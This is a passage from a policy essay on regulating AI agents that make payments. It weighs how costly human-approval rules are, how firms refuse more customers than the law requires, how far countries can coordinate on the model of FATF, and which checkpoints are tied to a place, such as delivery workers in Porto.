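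Legislators can reduce this harm by requiring a choice of methods. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the new payment rules would have required firms to offer authentication that suits people with disabilities, older people and people without a smartphone. Approving a budget once a week, by whatever method the person finds easiest, is also far less burdensome than approving every purchase.

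Firms that fear penalties tend to refuse more customers than the law requires. The JURIST commentary, by an Iranian lawyer, gives the example of a student in Iran who cannot buy a chess website membership, though no regulation forbids it. If a bank faced heavy fines for serving unregistered agents, it might find it easier to reject all agents, or all customers from certain countries. The EU's text tries to limit this for fraud warnings by saying that information shared between payment firms should not be grounds for closing an account without a detailed investigation. Rules on agents would need a similar safeguard and a way to appeal.

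Under current law, lawful agents have no interests of their own here, but their owners do. A potter who sells real mugs has to go through checks that exist because other people sell mugs they don't have. Nearly all fraud prevention burdens honest people in this way, and most customers accept it when the delay is short and the reason is clear.

### If rivals do not follow

A country that requires human approval may lose business to one that does not. How much it loses depends mostly on how much the rule costs companies. In the micropayment example, approving every payment would cost a company $161,000 a month, easily enough to make it move the work abroad. Approving a daily budget would take two and a half hours a month, and hardly any company would move to avoid that. An expensive rule may therefore protect people less than a cheaper one, even if it looks stricter.

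Law is better at solving the slightly different problem of competition between firms. A bank that chooses to slow payments to check them may lose customers to a faster bank. If the law requires every bank in the market to do this, none of them gains by dropping the check. The argument for making DNA screening compulsory is the same.

Anti-money-laundering rules offer mildly encouraging evidence that countries can coordinate. FATF has no power to make law, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks elsewhere are wary of countries on its public lists of weak performers. But the standards took decades to spread, much longer than AI agents are taking, and enforcement is still patchy.

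Some checkpoints cannot move to another country. An AI agent may run on a server anywhere, but a person delivering a parcel in Porto has to be in Porto. Portugal can therefore decide what a platform must tell that person without waiting for other countries to agree.
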